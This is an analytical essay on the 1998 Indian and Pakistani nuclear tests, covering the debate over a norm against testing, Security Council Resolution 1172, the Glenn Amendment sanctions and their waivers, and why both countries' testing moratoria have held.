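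Of the two governments, Pakistan's came closest to accepting the norm, by pleading necessity. In saying that Pakistan had no choice, Sharif was asking for an exception, and he did not claim that states in general may test. India accepted the norm too, through its moratorium, but only from the end of May 1998 onwards. In 1996 it had complained, among other things, that only the five recognized nuclear powers could refine their weapons without explosions. The government now told parliament that the tests had improved its scientists' ability to simulate new designs by computer. India was therefore offering to stop testing once it had some of the advantage it had complained about.

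To claim a sovereign right to test is to reject the norm, since any government could justify a test that way. The complaint about unfairness is harder to classify. If it is meant as a criticism of the five nuclear-weapon states, it supports a stricter rule that would bind everyone. But using it to justify India's tests implies that India didn't have to obey a rule that other states agreed to only after finishing their own tests. The legal defence doesn't address the norm, because it treats treaties as the only source of obligation.

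### The argument that India and Pakistan broke a rule

Bunn's answer to the legal defence begins by conceding its main point. Neither country had joined the NPT or signed the CTBT, so no treaty forbade them to test. His argument that they nonetheless broke a political commitment runs as follows:

1. Both governments had condemned testing in the General Assembly. They voted for the resolution of 1962 that condemned all nuclear weapon tests, and for one in 1978 that expressed "grave concern" at continued testing by the five. They supported similar resolutions for years afterwards.
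2. Both had acted in line with those votes. Before 1998 neither had openly tested a weapon, and India had called its 1974 explosion peaceful.
3. When a state supports a rule in public and follows it for decades, other states can fairly expect it to continue. That expectation creates a political commitment, even without a treaty.
4. India's turn against the CTBT in 1996 came too late to release it. Bunn takes this point from customary law, where a state can escape an emerging rule only by objecting early and consistently.
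5. The tests of May 1998 therefore broke a commitment.

The record is strongest against India. It told the UN in 1956 that nuclear tests violated "international law and international morality". When China first tested in 1964, an Indian delegate said that the 1962 resolution had already condemned the test. The record against Pakistan is thinner, as Bunn concedes. In 1995 India voted to deplore the latest Chinese and French tests, but Pakistan abstained.

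The argument is weakest in its claim about what other states could expect. By 1998 India had spent two years publicly refusing to join the CTBT, partly because joining would have limited its nuclear potential, so no foreign ministry had much reason to rely on a vote from 1962. The assurances India reportedly gave American officials in April 1998 are a better basis for complaint, though they concerned India's policy and were not a promise to the world.

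The argument also has the awkward implication that such votes bind only the states that condemned testing, not those that did most of it. The United States and the Soviet Union abstained on the 1962 resolution and went on testing. Bunn avoids this problem for 1998, because by then the five nuclear-weapon states had signed the CTBT and taken on a duty of their own. But the main testing states had no such commitment for most of the period in which India was supposedly building up its own.

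Bunn also considered the stronger claim that India had broken customary law, and he thought India's record before 1996 supported it. Other governments' statements after the tests count against it. In September 1998 the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency deplored the tests but also called on both countries to put their promises not to test "in legal form" by joining the CTBT. They would have had little need to ask for this if a legal duty already existed. The General Assembly adopted nearly identical language in December, by 118 votes to 9 with 33 abstentions. Bunn suggested that many governments thought it unfair to accuse India and Pakistan of breaking the law less than two years after the last of the five recognized nuclear powers had stopped testing.

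In *Nuclear Tests Violate International Norm*, a letter to an arms control journal, Bunn (1998) compared the ban on testing to the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, which binds even countries outside the UN, as Switzerland then was. The comparison has limits. Under a leading American statement of the law, which Bunn cites, a treaty can bind outsiders if states widely accept it and no significant number of important states rejects it. India and Pakistan had rejected both nuclear treaties, and Bunn admits that they "cannot be called unimportant states".

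Realists, who hold that states follow their security interests regardless of the rules, also object that even if a norm existed, it made no difference, because India and Pakistan tested anyway. Bunn replies that an occasional violation does not disprove a norm, especially if the violator suffers consequences, just as people breaking laws does not prove that laws have no effect.

That shows only that a norm can survive a violation. To answer the realists fully, Bunn would need evidence that the norm changed what these two governments did, and there is a little. The Congressional Research Service judged that Pakistan's leaders knew they had the most to lose internationally by testing first, and may have hoped for more sympathy if they tested in response to India. If so, the expected reaction affected the order of the tests, though it did not prevent them. But fear of losing foreign aid would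 have had the same effect, and the evidence does not distinguish that fear from the influence of the norm.

The same briefing concluded that the tests had "shattered" the norm, which it dated from China's last test in July 1996. On that view, the norm was a period without tests, which any test would end. If the norm is instead a shared expectation, other governments' reactions matter more.

### What the Security Council asked for

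On 2 June more than three-quarters of the 61 members of the Conference on Disarmament condemned the tests in a joint statement. Egypt, Iran and some other Islamic countries did not join, because the statement criticised neither Israel's nuclear weapons nor the five nuclear powers' slow progress on disarmament. On 4 June the foreign ministers of those five powers met in Geneva, condemned the tests and called on India and Pakistan to join the CTBT "immediately and unconditionally". They added that testing had not made either country a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT.

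On 6 June the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1172, sponsored by Japan, Sweden, Costa Rica and Slovenia. The United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998) gives the full text and summarizes the debate. The Council condemned the tests and made requests in language of varying strength, using its strongest verb, "demands", only for an end to testing.

| What the Council asked of India and Pakistan | Verb | Result |
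|---|---|---|
| Carry out no more nuclear tests | Demands | Met since 30 May 1998 |
| Stop developing nuclear weapons and do not deploy them | Calls upon | Not met |
| Stop producing material for nuclear weapons | Calls upon | Not met |
| Confirm policies against exporting weapons technology | Calls upon | Both said they had such policies |
| Join the NPT and CTBT without conditions | Urges | Neither has joined either treaty |
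| Take part in talks on a ban on producing such material | Urges | Both agreed in July 1998 |
| Resume talks with each other | Urges | Resumed in October 1998, without substantive agreement |

Pakistan's assurances about nuclear exports proved unreliable. In 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in its weapons programme, confessed to supplying nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

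It is hard to credit the Council for the halt in testing, the one firm demand that both countries met. India had declared its moratorium before the vote. Pakistan's government told the General Assembly in September that it had also declared one, so the Council's pressure may have contributed in Pakistan's case. At the same session, both governments suggested that they would join the CTBT within a year, but neither did.

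The Council also called on "all States" not to carry out nuclear explosions, in accordance with the CTBT. Bunn reads this as recognition that the no-testing norm applied to every state, including those that had not signed the treaty. The wording partly supports him, because the Council made no exception for non-signatories. But the Council demanded only of India and Pakistan that they refrain from testing. Its call on all states to refrain does not show that it thought every state already had a duty to do so.

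The Council imposed no penalty. It set no deadline and did not invoke Chapter VII of the UN Charter, under which it can order sanctions. It only "encouraged" states to block exports that might help the two countries' weapons and missile programmes. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, pointed out in the debate that the resolution contained no economic sanctions, and said the sanctions some governments had already imposed were unjustified. Russia had a veto, so a tougher resolution might well have failed.

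Most of the Council's requests in Resolution 1172 concerned possession of nuclear weapons, not testing. This makes the resolution harder to use as evidence for the testing norm, since some governments may have objected mainly to the arrival of two more nuclear powers. Canada's ambassador warned that if the number of official nuclear states could rise to seven, other countries would want to join. But the General Assembly had also deplored the Chinese and French tests of 1995, when both countries were already recognised nuclear-weapon states. Opposition to testing therefore existed apart from opposition to new nuclear powers, though the Assembly's response in 1995 was milder than the Council's in 1998.

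The Council had also never treated its permanent members this way. The ambassador of Costa Rica, which had co-sponsored the resolution, acknowledged that the Council had not protested against earlier nuclear tests "for reasons of global balance". Gambia's ambassador said that having different rules for different states could not be justified. Both countries voted for the resolution, so it lost no votes over the inconsistency, but the inconsistency did support India's complaint that the rules were unfair.

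### How India and Pakistan replied

Vajpayee answered in parliament on 8 June, in a statement that the Acronym Institute's *India & Pakistan Nuclear Tests* (1998) reproduces. He called the request not to test "redundant", because India had already stopped, and the request to end its nuclear and missile programmes "unacceptable". India was thus ready to accept a ban on further tests, but not any limit on its weapons. Vajpayee also blamed the tests on a flawed non-proliferation regime and objected to the Council's mention of Kashmir, the territory that India and Pakistan both claim.

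Pakistan's ambassador, Ahmad Kamal, attacked the resolution more broadly. He said that the Council's neglect had emboldened India, that the Council had refused to let Pakistan take part in its discussions, and that non-proliferation was outside its competence. He also said, "Treaty provisions cannot be enforced on non-parties." That is a good objection to treating the CTBT or the NPT as binding on Pakistan. It does not answer Bunn's argument, which rests on Pakistan's own votes and conduct, and Kamal did not mention those votes.

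On 12 June the foreign ministers of the G8, the seven largest industrial democracies and Russia, endorsed the Council's requests. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Ukraine, which had all given up nuclear weapons or weapons programmes, supported their statement. The ministers left each government to decide on its own penalties. Jointly, they agreed only to work to postpone World Bank and similar loans to India and Pakistan, except those for basic human needs. They said they would do the same to "any other country that will conduct nuclear tests".

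## The sanctions of 1998 and why they were lifted

The Security Council had not ordered any penalty, so each government decided for itself whether to penalize India and Pakistan. Most only condemned the tests. The United States imposed broad economic sanctions within days, and Japan and some smaller donors froze most of their aid. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions before the end of 1998 and waived the rest in September 2001.

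### What the sanctions were for

A government may punish a nuclear test to make the offender back down, to deter other states, or to put on record that the test was wrong. Strobe Talbott, who led the American talks with India and Pakistan after the tests, gave the last two aims. He said that sanctions would discourage other states from testing, and that they kept faith with the many countries that could have built nuclear weapons but had chosen not to. He also said that the law required the sanctions.

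Morrow and Carriere (1999), in *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan*, reprint the State Department's list of what it wanted from the two governments. The list closely followed the Security Council's requests.

Getting a government to back down is an awkward aim when it has broken a ban on testing, because it can't undo a test the way a state that exceeds a limit on warheads can dismantle the surplus. India and Pakistan were both willing to promise not to test again, but most of Washington's other demands fell outside the norm against testing.

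### How the Glenn Amendment worked

The American sanctions came from the Glenn Amendment, a 1977 law that Congress rewrote in 1994. Its sponsor was John Glenn, a senator from Ohio and former astronaut. It applies to any country outside the five that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. If such a country explodes a nuclear device, the president must report this to Congress and impose the penalties "forthwith". The definition of a device sets a very low threshold, an energy release greater than that of one pound of TNT, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions* (2001). The penalties were as follows:

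- an end to American aid, except food and humanitarian help
- an end to arms sales and to licences for exporting military equipment
- an end to military financing
- no credit, loan guarantees or other financial help from American government agencies
- American opposition to loans from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and similar lenders
- a ban on American banks lending to the offending government, except to buy food
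- a ban on exports of certain civilian goods with military uses.

The president could delay the penalties once, for up to 30 days of a congressional session, if he certified that imposing them immediately would harm national security. A delay would also have given Congress a fast-track procedure for passing a waiver. Clinton instead imposed the sanctions without delay, on India on 13 May and on Pakistan on 30 May. After that, only a new act of Congress could remove them, whatever India or Pakistan did, because the law had no provision for ending them.

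Leonard Weiss, Glenn's senior aide, later explained that the law gave the president no waiver because its drafters feared Reagan would overlook a Pakistani test. When Congress revised the law in 1981, his administration needed Pakistan's help to back Afghan fighters against the Soviet Union. Morrow and Carriere defend the lack of a waiver with an argument from the economist Thomas Schelling, that a threat is more believable when the person making it cannot later decide not to carry it out. But a penalty that cannot be lifted also gives the offender no reason to make concessions. In 1998 Brookings' *Crisis in South Asia* proposed that diplomacy supply the "exit strategy" the law lacked, by trading sanctions relief for restraint on testing, deployment and exports.

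The Glenn Amendment exempted the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, so China and France could test in 1995 and 1996 without risking any of these penalties. It therefore enforced the rule against new nuclear powers more than the norm against testing. Still, it took a nuclear explosion to trigger the penalties. India had shown in 1974 that it could build a nuclear device, but the amendment imposed no penalties on it until it tested again.

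Pakistan's position was different because Washington had already punished it for developing the bomb. The Symington Amendment of 1976 cut off aid to countries that traded in uncontrolled enrichment technology, and President Carter applied it to Pakistan in 1979. The Pressler Amendment of 1985 made aid to Pakistan depend on a yearly certificate that it had no nuclear device. In 1990 the first President Bush declined to sign one, which ended nearly all aid and blocked the delivery of 28 F-16 fighters. Congress narrowed the Pressler ban to military aid in 1995, but Morrow and Carriere found that by 1998 there was no direct American aid left to cut. Washington had already punished Pakistan's weapons programme with a penalty that it might otherwise have held back to deter a test.

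### Japan's aid freeze and the postponed loans

Japan was a much larger donor than the United States, so its sanctions cost both countries more in direct aid. On 13 May it stopped new grants to India, except for emergencies and small local projects, and withdrew its offer to host a meeting of India's donors in Tokyo. It stopped new loans the next day, after India's second round of tests. On 29 May it took similar steps against Pakistan, according to the Japan Institute of International Affairs' *インド・パキスタンの核実験* (1999), a chronology of the tests and reactions to them. Morrow and Carriere put the cancelled Japanese loans to India at $1.2 billion. Pakistan lost access to a loan programme worth $231 million in 1997–98 and to about $55 million in grants.

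Fourteen countries suspended aid. Japan suspended the most, followed by Germany with $168 million and Sweden with $119 million, both in aid to India. Australia cancelled $2.6 million. Britain, France, Russia and China imposed no economic penalties. At the G8 summit in Birmingham on 15 May, the United States asked for joint sanctions on India, and Britain, France and Russia refused.

That refusal came while Pakistan was deciding whether to test. Its finance minister and business leaders opposed a test because they expected sanctions, so the threat had some effect in Islamabad. But Nawaz Sharif said he was disappointed that Britain, France and Russia would not punish India, and newspapers reported that China had promised not to punish Pakistan if it tested. Sharif may have overstated his disappointment, since he would soon have to justify Pakistan's own tests. Even so, Pakistan was the first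 government that punishing India could have deterred, and it saw three leading powers decline to take part.

The postponed international loans did more damage than the lost aid. The United States needed partners to block a loan, because it held less than 18% of the votes in the IMF and the World Bank, and the seven largest industrial democracies together held about 45%. It first asked the World Bank to halt lending to India. Japan and Canada agreed, but a majority did not, and the members compromised on 26 May by postponing $865 million in loans. In June the G8 agreed to extend this approach to Pakistan. The boards of these institutions rarely vote. Managers don't present a loan if they learn that members with most of the votes oppose it.

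### Why the same measures hurt Pakistan more

| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign reserves in April 1998 | $26 billion, about six months of imports | $1.4 billion, about three months of imports |
| Outside finance most at risk | New project loans, which pay out over four to eight years | $1.2 billion still to come from an IMF credit |
| Reserves later in 1998 | Above the April level by October | $458 million in early November |
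| Stock market against the rest of Asia | 6% lower within three days of the first tests | 34% lower by mid-July |

India had plenty of foreign exchange reserves, and its foreign aid came as project loans that were paid out slowly. The sanctions stopped new commitments but not payments already committed, so aid payments to India fell by only 5% in the year to March 1999. Private investors reacted faster. Net capital inflows between April and June 1998 were $4.2 billion lower than a year earlier, or about 1% of GDP. The government replaced the money by selling bonds to Indians living abroad. These figures come from Morrow and Carriere.

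Pakistan needed about $2 billion from abroad in 1998 to keep its reserves from falling. It had agreed a $1.56 billion credit with the IMF in October 1997 but had yet to receive most of it. Once investors saw that the sanctions would hold up the rest, new private investment virtually stopped. By mid-July a dollar cost 63 rupees on the open market, up from 45 in early May. Arab lenders had discussed a $1.5 billion rescue, but the Islamic Development Bank, which was arranging it, wanted Pakistan to reach agreement with Washington and the IMF first. By September the bank could offer only $200 million. The government cut its growth forecast for 1998–99 from 6% to 3.1%, and Ishaq Dar, the finance minister, said, "We never expected to have that serious impact."

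Sanctions were not the only thing hurting both economies. Pakistan froze foreign-currency bank accounts on the day of its first test, which stopped remittances from Pakistanis abroad. India's June budget alarmed investors, and Morrow and Carriere think economic policy explains most of the fall in Indian shares over the rest of the year. The tests also raised the risk of war. *India and Pakistan Go Nuclear* (1999), a study of stock prices, found that Pakistan's market fell 10.59% in response to India's tests, before Pakistan had done anything that would bring sanctions.

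The timing of market moves is the best evidence that the sanctions had a separate effect. Indian shares fell almost 10% against the rest of Asia just after Washington published the details of the sanctions on 18 June, and rose about 12% after the Senate voted to weaken them in July. Pakistani shares rose 10.5% in November on the news that Clinton was easing them. Neither country changed its nuclear policy on those days.

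The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999) gave lower estimates. It used an economic model to put the cost of reimposing the American measures at $320 million for India and only $57 million for Pakistan, and it reported that Pakistan's economy grew by 5.4% in 1998. The two studies differ on Pakistan mostly because they measured different things. The commission estimated the effect of American sanctions alone, while Morrow and Carriere included the coalition that held up the IMF's money. The growth figure is also close to the 5.3% that Morrow and Carriere give for the financial year that ended in June 1998, a month after the tests, so it may be weak evidence of the sanctions' effect. Both studies found that India suffered little overall.

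### How Washington lifted the sanctions

| Date | What Washington lifted | What India and Pakistan had conceded |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 1998 | Limits on credit for farm exports, until September 1999; limits on medicine and fertiliser, permanently | Nothing in exchange |
| 21 October 1998 | Congress let the president waive most economic sanctions for one year | In September both had said they would move towards joining the CTBT within a year |
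| 7 November 1998 | Clinton announced the return of trade finance, bank lending and military training, and support for IMF help to Pakistan | Halts to testing, the CTBT pledge, promises of tighter export controls, and talks with each other and on bomb material |
| 25–27 October 1999 | Congress made the waiver power permanent and extended it to military sanctions; Clinton used part of it | Nothing new; neither had signed the CTBT |
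| 22 September 2001 | President George W. Bush waived everything that remained | No new nuclear concession; Pakistan was helping the United States against the Taliban |

Wheat growers won the first exemption. Pakistan was the leading foreign buyer of the white wheat grown in the Pacific Northwest, and without government credit American sellers could not compete for a large Pakistani order in mid-July. The Senate voted 98 to 0 to exempt farm exports. Clinton signed the bill the day before bidding closed, and American farmers won the order. Robert Hathaway, who followed the debates for the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000), found that the House hardly mentioned non-proliferation. The Trade Commission later estimated from a model that the credits worked like an export subsidy, and that withholding them would save the United States about $27 million overall. But the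 growers and their senators knew who stood to lose sales.

The Senate's farm bill originally let the president waive other sanctions too. Glenn threatened to filibuster it, and his colleagues removed that provision. On 15 July the Senate passed a similar waiver power as a separate amendment by Sam Brownback, a Republican from Kansas. Glenn was away training for a space shuttle flight, and one insider later admitted to Hathaway that the timing was more than a coincidence. The Clinton administration and American companies doing business in India wanted the amendment, which became law in October.

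The White House's *Easing of Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (1998) presented the November easing as a response to steps the two governments had taken. The exception was the IMF's help for Pakistan, which it described as a response only to a financial emergency. Washington and its partners had already agreed in July to let the IMF reopen negotiations. The block on IMF help hurt Pakistan more than any other sanction, and it was among the first that Washington relaxed, because American officials feared that an economic collapse would strengthen Islamic radicals or tempt Pakistan to sell nuclear technology for cash.

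By September 1999, when the CTBT pledges fell due, India had published a draft plan for nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air, and Pakistan had been responsible for an armed incursion at Kargil in Kashmir. On 12 October the Pakistani army overthrew Sharif's government. Within two days both houses of Congress passed a defence budget containing a second Brownback law, which let the president waive all the Glenn sanctions and the older Symington and Pressler sanctions. Hathaway points out that this left Pakistan better placed under American non-proliferation law than at any time since 1990.

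He attributes the change partly to American politics. The number of Indian-Americans had roughly tripled since 1980, to 1.2 million, and 115 members of the House had joined a group that promoted ties with India. Companies wanted access to the Indian market, and some legislators saw India as a counterweight to China. The administration had always disliked having to apply the Pressler Amendment and wanted more freedom to bargain. Pakistan had fewer supporters in Congress, and the coup had brought a separate ban on aid. Clinton therefore restored most non-military programmes for India, including grants to protect elephants, rhinoceroses and tigers, but only farm credits and bank loans for Pakistan.

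In the summer of 2001 the new Bush administration was preparing to lift the remaining sanctions, mainly for India's sake. Senator Joseph Biden, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, wrote in support on 24 August, and 50 members of the House did so on 5 September. But according to Wagner's *Bush Waives Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India, Pakistan*, the administration apparently preferred to lift the sanctions on both countries at once, and it had not decided what to do about Pakistan. After the attacks of 11 September, the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, so the administration waived the sanctions on both. "We intend to support those who support us," a State Department spokesman said. India's finance minister welcomed the waiver but said that, apart from some defence supplies, the sanctions "had no meaning" for the Indian economy.

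### What the sanctions achieved

Morrow and Carriere declined to judge whether the sanctions changed Indian or Pakistani policy, because Washington eased them too soon for a fair test. India and Pakistan offered nearly the same concessions in 1998, although the sanctions hurt Pakistan much more, which suggests that economic harm did not produce the concessions. Pakistan may have been unwilling to go further than India however severe the sanctions were. In that case, more pressure on Pakistan alone would have achieved little, and pressure on India was weak from the start.

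The sanctions worked better as a statement that the tests were wrong, at least at first, and several governments gave something up to make it. Japan cancelled more than a billion dollars in loans to a large Asian partner. The American measures put about $500 million of pending exports to India at risk, and the Trade Commission estimated that they would cost the American economy $161 million a year. These sums were modest for two large economies, but the Security Council's resolution had cost its members nothing.

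The way the sanctions ended weakened that statement. The White House tied the November 1998 easing to restraint, which is consistent with still thinking the tests were wrong. The farm exemption and the waivers of 1999 and 2001 served other American interests, and by then Washington was in effect treating the tests as a past offence that mattered less than wheat, trade or Afghanistan. It never declared the tests legitimate, and it still refused to recognise either country as a nuclear-weapon state. Between 2005 and 2008, it negotiated an agreement that opened nuclear trade with India.

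### Whether quick relief made testing look cheap

In *Fresh start or shameful retreat on South Asia?*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in December 1999, Hathaway reported that many specialists feared the second Brownback law would send the wrong message to Iran, Iraq and North Korea. Morrow and Carriere also disliked the broad waivers, but they were concerned about a different group of states. Iran, Iraq and North Korea had little to fear from the Glenn Amendment because they were already cut off from much of the world economy. It might deter states that borrowed and traded widely, and they would notice if Washington stopped enforcing it. Morrow and Carriere therefore wanted to keep the sanctions automatic and make Congress pass a separate act for any waiver.

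Nicholas Miller, an American political scientist, thinks that most people look for the effect of sanctions in the wrong place. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues as follows:

1. Before starting a nuclear weapons programme, a government considers the risk of sanctions.
2. A government that relies on the United States for trade, aid or protection has a great deal to lose. If it believes the threat, it doesn't start.
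3. The governments that go ahead are mostly those with little to lose.
4. Sanctions then fall on the governments least likely to give in, so their record looks poor even if the threat has worked well.

Counting only the sanctions that governments impose therefore leaves out the countries that the threat of sanctions deterred. Miller dates this deterrent effect to the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat believable by writing it into law. He found that sanctions since then had failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way but had helped to prevent new ones. His evidence consists of statistics on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a set of American sanctions cases, and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes.

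India fits this pattern well, since it had large reserves and little American aid. Pakistan fits less well, because it depended heavily on outside finance and tested anyway. It had started its programme in the 1970s, before the threat of sanctions became believable by Miller's dating, and Dar's surprise suggests that the government underestimated their cost. The threat may also have delayed India's tests. Morrow and Carriere cite a former Indian president, Ramaswamy Venkataraman, who said that India had finished preparing a test in 1983 and shelved it under international pressure, as it did again in 1995. He did not say how much of that pressure came from the prospect of sanctions.

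Miller's argument is about starting a weapons programme, and a state could in principle build weapons without testing them. The export controls that followed India's 1974 explosion may also have kept some states from starting. A country that depends on American protection has less need for its own bomb, regardless of sanctions.

Easing sanctions does not necessarily undermine this kind of deterrence. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that the threat of sanctions works only if governments also believe that restraint will spare them. He criticises Washington for continuing to punish countries that had limited their programmes, such as Iraq in the 1990s and Iran after 2018. By that reasoning, easing sanctions in return for a halt to testing can make the next threat more effective, while easing them in return for nothing weakens it. The United States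 eased sanctions in November 1998 partly in return for such a halt, but its other steps were closer to relief in return for nothing.

To show that quick sanctions relief made the penalties for testing look light, Hathaway's worried specialists would need to find a government that depended on the United States, had held back from seeking a bomb before 1998, and moved towards one afterwards. Ideally, records would show its leaders discussing how lightly India and Pakistan had been punished. North Korea is a poor example because it had little American trade or aid to lose, and it later tested despite much heavier UN sanctions.

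Miller would need examples of governments that wanted nuclear weapons, could have built them, and decided not to because they feared sanctions. South Korea and Taiwan both relied on the United States for their defence, so their fear of sanctions is hard to separate from their fear of losing that protection. He would also need cases from after 2001, because his statistics end in 2000, before Bush's final waiver, and can't show whether the threat of sanctions still deterred governments after it.

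On paper, the threat of sanctions survived. The Brownback laws named only India and Pakistan, so any other country making its first test would still face the full Glenn penalties. The 1999 law also provides that its waivers lapse if either country tests again. The political precedent is less reassuring. Congress had already waived the Symington sanctions on Pakistan in 1981, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Pakistan's Sanction Waivers* (2001) recounts, and another war in Afghanistan brought relief in 2001. A government considering a test could reasonably conclude that American sanctions last until the United States needs its help with something else, though few governments could count on that need arising in time.

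## Why India and Pakistan have not tested again

Neither India nor Pakistan has tested a nuclear weapon since 30 May 1998, although the United States began easing its sanctions within weeks and neither country has joined the CTBT. Both broke the norm against testing and now follow it without accepting a legal obligation to do so.

A government that has stopped testing might be complying with the norm, meaning that it treats the rule as binding and would keep to it even if a test were useful. It might simply have no need for a test. Or it might have struck a bargain, giving up tests for as long as other states give it something in return. These motives look the same from outside until something changes, such as a new need for test data or the loss of those benefits. Even a long pause doesn't show which motive applies, since India waited 24 years after its 1974 explosion and then tested again.

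### The two moratoria

Vajpayee defended India's new moratorium in parliament on 27 May 1998, two weeks after its last test. "Restraint, however, has to arise from strength," he said, in the statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *South Asia Nuclear Crisis* (1998). In other words, India could stop because it had finished testing. Its weapons scientists had announced ten days earlier that the tests had supplied critical data on designs of different yields. When a reporter asked whether India could now develop weapons within the limits of the CTBT, Rajagopala Chidambaram, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, called it a good question but declined to comment.

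Pakistan declared its own moratorium on 11 June, according to Rediff's *Pakistan stays N-tests, offers fresh peace talks with India* (1998). The Security Council had demanded an end to testing five days earlier, and the G8 foreign ministers were to meet the next day to discuss penalties. The timing suggests outside pressure, though Pakistan had also just matched India's tests and had little reason to test again.

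Pakistan then set out the terms on which it would refrain from further tests. *Ambassador Munir Akram's statement in the Conference on Disarmament* (1998) argued that Pakistan's tests had been consistent with the CTBT. Article IX lets a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject put its supreme interests at risk, and Akram argued that an enemy's nuclear tests were surely such an event. If a member could lawfully have left the treaty and tested, he reasoned, nobody could fault a state that had never signed for testing. He called the CTBT an "all or nothing" treaty, under which one state's tests released the others.

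This is a better defence than Pakistan's earlier plea that it had no choice, because it relies on an exception already in the rule. The defence also makes Pakistan's restraint depend on India's. Akram said Pakistan's position on the CTBT was no longer linked to its neighbours, but in the next sentence he made joining the treaty depend partly on an assurance that India would not test again.

### The American talks and the Lahore memorandum

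Strobe Talbott had by then opened talks with both governments. He met Jaswant Singh, Vajpayee's envoy, for six rounds between June and December 1998, and he negotiated with Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad, in Islamabad in July. Vajpayee described the Indian talks to the upper house of parliament on 15 December, in a debate recorded in Rajya Sabha's *Bilateral Talks with United States* (1998). They had narrowed to four subjects:

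- On the CTBT, India remained willing to turn its moratorium into a legal obligation.
- It would join negotiations on a ban on producing material for bombs, but would not stop production in the meantime.
- It was tightening its export controls, and wanted better access to advanced technology in return.
- It would explain its plans for nuclear forces but would not negotiate about them.

Testing was thus the activity India was most willing to give up. Vajpayee assured parliament that India's scientists had judged that accepting the treaty would not endanger the "safety and effectiveness" of the country's nuclear deterrent. He had an interest in saying so, since he was defending a concession to sceptical members, but his refusal to stop making bomb material suggests that he knew which limits would harm the deterrent.

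In February 1999 Vajpayee met Nawaz Sharif in Lahore, and their foreign secretaries signed a memorandum on reducing nuclear risks. Under the memorandum's fourth point, each side would keep to its own moratorium on testing unless, "in exercise of its national sovereignty", it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests (Disarmament Diplomacy, *The Lahore Declaration*, 1999).

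This escape clause comes from treaties like the CTBT, but it is looser. The CTBT lets a state withdraw only over events related to the treaty's subject, and only after six months' notice. The Lahore clause has neither condition, so a government could invoke it over a border war and test the next day.

Within months, the two countries fought a border war at Kargil in Kashmir, and neither government invoked the clause. They didn't invoke it during the military standoff of 2001–02 or the four days of fighting in May 2025 either. People still hold up the memorandum as a positive example, according to The Diplomat's *Looking Back at the 1999 India-Pakistan Lahore Declaration* (2022). The memorandum itself probably deserves little credit, since it let each side decide when its promise lapsed. But the moratoria survived crises that would have given either government a plausible excuse to test.

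The moratoria also survived the failure of the American effort to bring both countries into the CTBT. The US Senate voted down the treaty in October 1999, and Washington could hardly keep pressing India and Pakistan to join it after that. If the two countries had adopted the moratoria only as a step toward signing, they would have had good reason to end them then.

### Pakistan's offer of a bilateral ban

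Pakistan has repeatedly proposed a firmer commitment than the Lahore clause. It suggested a bilateral agreement against testing in 1987, according to an article from CISS, a strategic studies centre in Islamabad, and Akram offered one again in July 1998. Pakistan made its fullest offer in August 2016. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pakistan and a Bilateral Non-Testing Agreement With India*, Pakistan's foreign ministry explained that either government could drop its moratorium alone, whereas a bilateral agreement would bind both and be difficult to leave. The agreement could also take effect immediately, without waiting for the CTBT.

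India did not take up the offer, which Pakistan had announced at a press briefing. India's published reply to the briefing was the High Commission of India's *Official Spokesperson's response to the statement by Advisor on Foreign Affairs* (2016). It addressed a separate invitation to discuss Kashmir and called for talks on cross-border terrorism instead.

CISS takes India's silence on Pakistan's non-testing offer as a sign that India hopes to test again. Indian analysts distrusted Pakistan's motives. *No First Use Over Non-Testing* (2016), published by IDSA, a government-funded institute in New Delhi, argued that Pakistan wanted to impress the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which both countries were trying to join, and that India already had a moratorium. The suspicion is reasonable, but the offer could still have been useful even if Pakistan made it for selfish reasons.

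India had a stronger reason to refuse. Any case India has for further tests concerns China, and an agreement with Pakistan would have bound India but not China. Pakistan would have given up much less, because it has no comparable rival besides India and says it will not test first. Pakistan (2022) told a CTBT meeting that it had recently repeated the offer and hoped for a positive response.

### How India's fuel came to depend on its moratorium

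India gained no nuclear trade from its testing moratorium in the first seven years. It has little high-grade uranium ore, and by the mid-2000s shortages were forcing it to run its power reactors well below capacity. It could not easily import more uranium, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group required full-scope safeguards and India would not open its weapons sites to inspection.

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, issued a joint statement that offered a way round this rule. India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, accept international inspection of the civilian ones, and continue its moratorium on testing. Bush would ask Congress to change American law and ask the other suppliers to change their rules.

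In December 2006, Congress passed the Hyde Act, which let the president waive the requirement for full inspections in India's case. The waiver would end if the president determined that India had exploded another nuclear device.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so all 45 members had to accept an exemption for India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that wanted it to end automatically if India tested, but India would not agree. Instead, its foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly restated the moratorium on 5 September 2008. The group approved the exemption the next day and listed the moratorium among the commitments it relied on. India and the United States signed their own trade agreement that October. Its text does not mention testing, so Singh could tell parliament that India had kept its right to test.

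India would therefore break no treaty by testing. The consequences would come from other countries' laws and from their decisions about trade.

| Arrangement | What an Indian test would lead to | How automatic it is |
|---|---|---|
| Hyde Act (2006) | The waiver for India ends, and older American law again blocks nuclear exports | Follows once the president determines that India has tested; he can seek an exception to the export ban |
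| Glenn Amendment | The economic penalties of 1998 return | Mandatory, because the later waivers lapse |
| US–India agreement (2008) | Washington may end cooperation and ask for American fuel and equipment back | Discretionary; it must first consult India and must pay compensation |
| Suppliers' exemption (2008) | Members meet, and may stop their sales | Discretionary |

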